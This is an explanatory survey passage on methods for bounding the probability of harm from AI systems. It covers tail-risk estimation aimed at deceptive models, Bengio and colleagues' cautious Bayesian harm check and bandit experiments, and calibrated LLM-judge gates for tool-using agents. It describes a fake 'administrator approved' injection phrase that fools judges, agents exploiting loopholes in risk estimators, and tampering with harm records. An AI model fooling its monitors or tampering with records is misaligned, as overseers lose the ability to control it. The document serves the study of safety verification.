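The comparison's "true" probabilities for the rarest tokens are rough, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero and their scoring rule can't handle zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true values in practice.

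Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and a new estimator that applies adaptive multi-level splitting, which earlier researchers used on noisy images, to a smooth distribution fitted to the model's activations. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

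For a safety claim, overestimating the probability of failure is better than underestimating it. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule reflects this, as it penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4. But neither activation method gives an upper bound. The older one assumes independence that may not hold, and the newer one measures the tail of a fitted distribution, which may differ from the real tail.

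### Why settle for a best estimate?

The Center estimates these probabilities without trying to prove the estimates correct. Calculating the probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard for functions in general, so no efficient method is likely to work on every network. A reasonable estimate can also be easy to make when a proof is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value from which nobody knows how to recover the input. Searching for an input that gives a chosen output is hopeless, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2^−256, which there is no good reason to doubt.

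Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a later version of the plan. Its central conjecture is that for any network architecture, some method that reads the weights can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can, when performance is averaged over random networks with that architecture. The method may make unproven assumptions, such as independence, but it may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This rule is aimed at deceptive models, whose observed behaviour is misleading.

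*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a sample-free method needs much less computation than sampling to estimate the average output of wide MLPs, the simplest type of neural network. However, these networks have random weights and have not been trained, so the result does not cover anything a network learns in training, such as a harmful goal.

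To cover trained networks, the Center wants to record each new piece of structure as it appears during training and feed it to the estimator. It has strong reasons not to rely on the finished weights, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. But according to the same account, the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate.

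Some objections would remain even if that worked. An estimate has no confidence level, so nobody writing a safety case can tell how often such estimates are too low. Training a model to lower the estimate can do so by making the estimate less accurate, as well as by improving the model's behaviour. Correlations between features may also come from the world and leave no trace in the weights, in which case no analysis of the model will reveal them. The RSA-2048 trigger is still a problem too, because any distribution testers can construct gives the correct factors a negligible probability. The Center hopes eventually to match whatever the model can predict about its future inputs, but it has no method for this yet.

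On present evidence, tail-risk estimation is a speculative research direction with one clean theoretical result. Its most promising use is to flag suspect models, which requires far less accuracy than a guarantee.

### A cautious bound on each action

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks each action before the model takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a check could bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

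The system keeps a list of theories, each with a posterior probability given the data so far. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Averaging these predictions can be dangerous, because the other theories may outweigh the true one. Taking the highest prediction from any theory is safe but would block nearly every action, since some far-fetched theory will always predict that harm is likely.

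Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. They pick the theory with the highest product as the cautious choice and use its prediction as the risk estimate. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while theory B has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so they pick B and estimate the risk at 50%. Averaging the two predictions, weighted by their posteriors, would give 5.9%.

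Let w be a theory's posterior and h its predicted harm. The cautious theory has the highest product, so

w(true) × h(true) ≤ w(cautious) × h(cautious),

and therefore

h(true) ≤ h(cautious) × w(cautious) / w(true).

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most plausible one. The ratio of posteriors is then at most 1, so the true risk is at most the cautious theory's prediction.

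The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" takes. In the example, if B's posterior were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its product would be 0.005, below A's 0.0099, so the check would return a risk of about 1%. If B were true, the real risk would be 50%. More data would correct this, but the theorem gives the operator no way to tell whether there is enough.

An agent's observations aren't independent draws either, since its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a weaker fact: with probability at least 1 − γ, the true theory's posterior never falls below γ times its prior. (The inverse of the posterior doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a chance γ of ever reaching 1/γ times its starting value.) Putting this into the inequality gives

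true risk ≤ highest product of posterior and harm / (γ × prior of the true theory).

With γ = 1% and a prior of one in 1,000, the divisor is one in 100,000. A theory with a posterior of 0.1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm is enough to raise the bound to 1, which makes it vacuous.

A stronger version takes the highest prediction among sufficiently plausible theories. A theory qualifies if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and every more plausible theory. If α is below γ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the true theory qualifies and the bound holds at every step. But α must be tiny, below one in 100,000 in the same example, so even very implausible theories can block an action.

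### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their checks on a small game. An agent chooses among ten arms, each of which gives a random reward whose average depends on a hidden list of ten binary digits. The agent aims for high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and a game lasts at most 25 steps.

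Over 10,000 games, the stronger check with α near zero rejected almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both rare. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem gives no guarantee here when α is above one in 1,024, and a 99% guarantee requires α below about one in 100,000, where the agent can do very little.

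Even with a check that had access to the hidden digits, the agent often died when the check allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

A separate test without the check in force gave a result that matters more for robustness. Overall, the stronger method's estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem requires, even at large α, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

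### From an accurate estimate to a safe gate

Let r(a) be the true probability that action a causes harm in the current situation, and let R(a) be the estimate. A gate allows an action only if R(a) ≤ δ. Suppose the estimate is too low by at most η on every action that anyone can propose. Then every allowed action satisfies

r(a) ≤ R(a) + η ≤ δ + η.

This is a per-input bound, and η is a robustness bound on the estimator. It limits only how far the estimator can underestimate risk, and it holds for every action and situation the estimator could be given. With δ = 0.001 and η = 0.0001, no allowed action has a risk above 0.0011, however the agent chose it.

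In principle, η could be calculated from test results and a Lipschitz constant. If the estimate is too low by at most e at the tested actions, every possible action lies within distance d of a tested one, and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then η = e + L·d. This might work for a robot arm, but an agent that writes emails and code has no useful measure of distance between actions. Certificates for prompts had the same problem.

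An estimate that is accurate only on average gives a much weaker safety guarantee. Suppose there are a million possible actions, and the estimate is exact except on 100 of them, which it rates as perfectly safe although they are certain to cause harm. The average error is one in 10,000, and an agent that proposes actions at random proposes one of those 100 about once in 10,000 tries. But if harmful actions serve an agent's goal best and it can search all million, it will propose one of the 100 every time.

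The agent needs no intent to deceive, only a goal that is correlated with harm, as in the bandit game. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, made the general argument in 2023. Many plans for safe AI use a helper model to train or check the main model, for instance by scoring its answers. This puts the main model under pressure to find answers that the helper scores wrongly, so it acts as an attacker on the helper, and a more capable main model is a stronger attacker. Bengio and colleagues list the same issue among their open problems, asking how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

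The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the system records harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a cautious check can keep considering both theories and treat the first act of tampering as a harm to avoid.

### Certified gates for agents that use tools

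*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out what such a gate can guarantee for a language-model agent that sends emails, moves money or edits files. The gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect and allows or blocks it.

A program can check some rules exactly, without estimating probabilities, such as whether a transfer would exceed a daily cap or whether the user has revoked access. A gate that blocks every violation of such a rule enforces it against any sequence of proposed actions, including those caused by a jailbreak, provided that the data it reads (such as the clock) are correct. This only works for rules whose violations always show up in a finite record of events. A gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the payment has already been made by the time the confirmation fails to arrive.

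Other rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal information to strangers. For these, the gate relies on a judge, usually another language model, that scores each action. The developer collects examples of violations and sets the score threshold so that the judge misses a violation with probability at most δ/H, where H is the number of steps in a run. Summing this bound over the steps shows that the probability of an unsafe run is at most δ. This holds for finite samples and any distribution, if violations during deployment are exchangeable with the examples.

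With n examples of violations, standard calibration can certify a miss rate no lower than 1/(n + 1). For δ = 1% and runs of 100 steps, the target miss rate is one in 10,000, which requires at least 9,999 violations. With fewer, the only gate it can certify is one that blocks everything. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor of H, so 99 runs could be enough for the same δ, but the runs must then be exchangeable with those in use.

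An adversary breaks the assumption. Ray considers one who can change what the judge reads, for example by inserting a limited number of tokens into a web page that the agent has opened, without changing the action itself. Let η be the largest increase in the miss probability that such changes can cause at any threshold. The bound becomes

Pr[unsafe run] ≤ δ + H·η.

With δ = 1%, H = 100 and η = 0.1%, the bound is 11%, and with H = 1,000 it is vacuous. A developer who has proved a limit on η can restore the original δ by calibrating to a miss rate of δ/H − η, but only if η is below δ/H. For δ = 1% and 100 steps, η must be below one in 10,000, and longer runs require a more robust judge.

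Ray's experiments suggest that current judges are far from this. Inserting one fixed 16-token phrase, which claimed that an administrator had approved the action, raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Since η covers the worst change and the worst threshold, it must be at least as large as the increase from this one phrase. Even the smallest of those increases, if accurate, makes the bound vacuous within five steps. A stricter threshold might be less vulnerable, so the result doesn't rule out every calibrated gate, but no judge in the study has a proved limit on η.

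The calibration results were poor even without an attack. Ray used 23 judges to score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. At a target miss rate of 5% for a single step, every calibrated gate blocked every instruction. The sample size alone explains this, because each calibration set contained only 17 or 18 of the 35 violations, too few to certify a miss rate below 5.3%. At a target of 10%, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

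A gate also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks under attack, with and without gates. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it. After a block, the agent tries something else, sometimes with a worse result. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore can't establish how safe it will be with one.

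### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a programme that would base safety on such checks. A system would have a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification of which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks each plan against both and gives a quantitative guarantee. Bengio and colleagues' bound is one design for the verifier, and Ray describes existing guardrails for agents as instances of the programme.

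Supporters of quantitative safety guarantees argue that testing has limits, which are most serious for a model that may recognise tests. Engineers of other safety-critical systems already provide such guarantees, and supporters think a machine that could outthink its operators should meet at least the same standard. A verifier also only has to check an AI's plan, which may be much easier than understanding the AI that made it.

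The main objection is that the proof applies only to the world model, which may not match the real world. If a verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the total risk could be just over 1%. Physics provides a good model for an aircraft controller, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to an email or what a stretch of synthetic DNA will do in a body. Writing the specification is just as hard, since "unacceptable harm" has no formal definition.

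Considering many theories at once, as Bengio and colleagues do, answers part of this objection because the calculation then includes uncertainty about the world and about what the specification means. But the true theory still has to be on the list. If it isn't, independent data will lead the system to the listed theories that are statistically closest to the truth, and a theory can predict everyday events very well while being wrong about a one-in-a-million harm. For any realistic list, the calculation also has to be approximated, probably by a neural network, which would then need its own robustness bound.

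These objections are strong against a guarantee for a general-purpose agent in the open world, at least with present methods. They are much weaker for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, where engineers can test the world model thoroughly and the specification is short.

As of late 2026, no developer of a leading AI model appears to have published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that rests on a robustness bound. Developers rely mostly on tests of dangerous capabilities, attempted jailbreaks, monitoring and limits on access. These can give good evidence, but none of them proves an upper bound on the probability of harm under attack. The closest thing to such a bound in today's agents is a hard limit on a tool, such as a spending cap, which holds for every prompt but covers only harm that can be written as such a limit.
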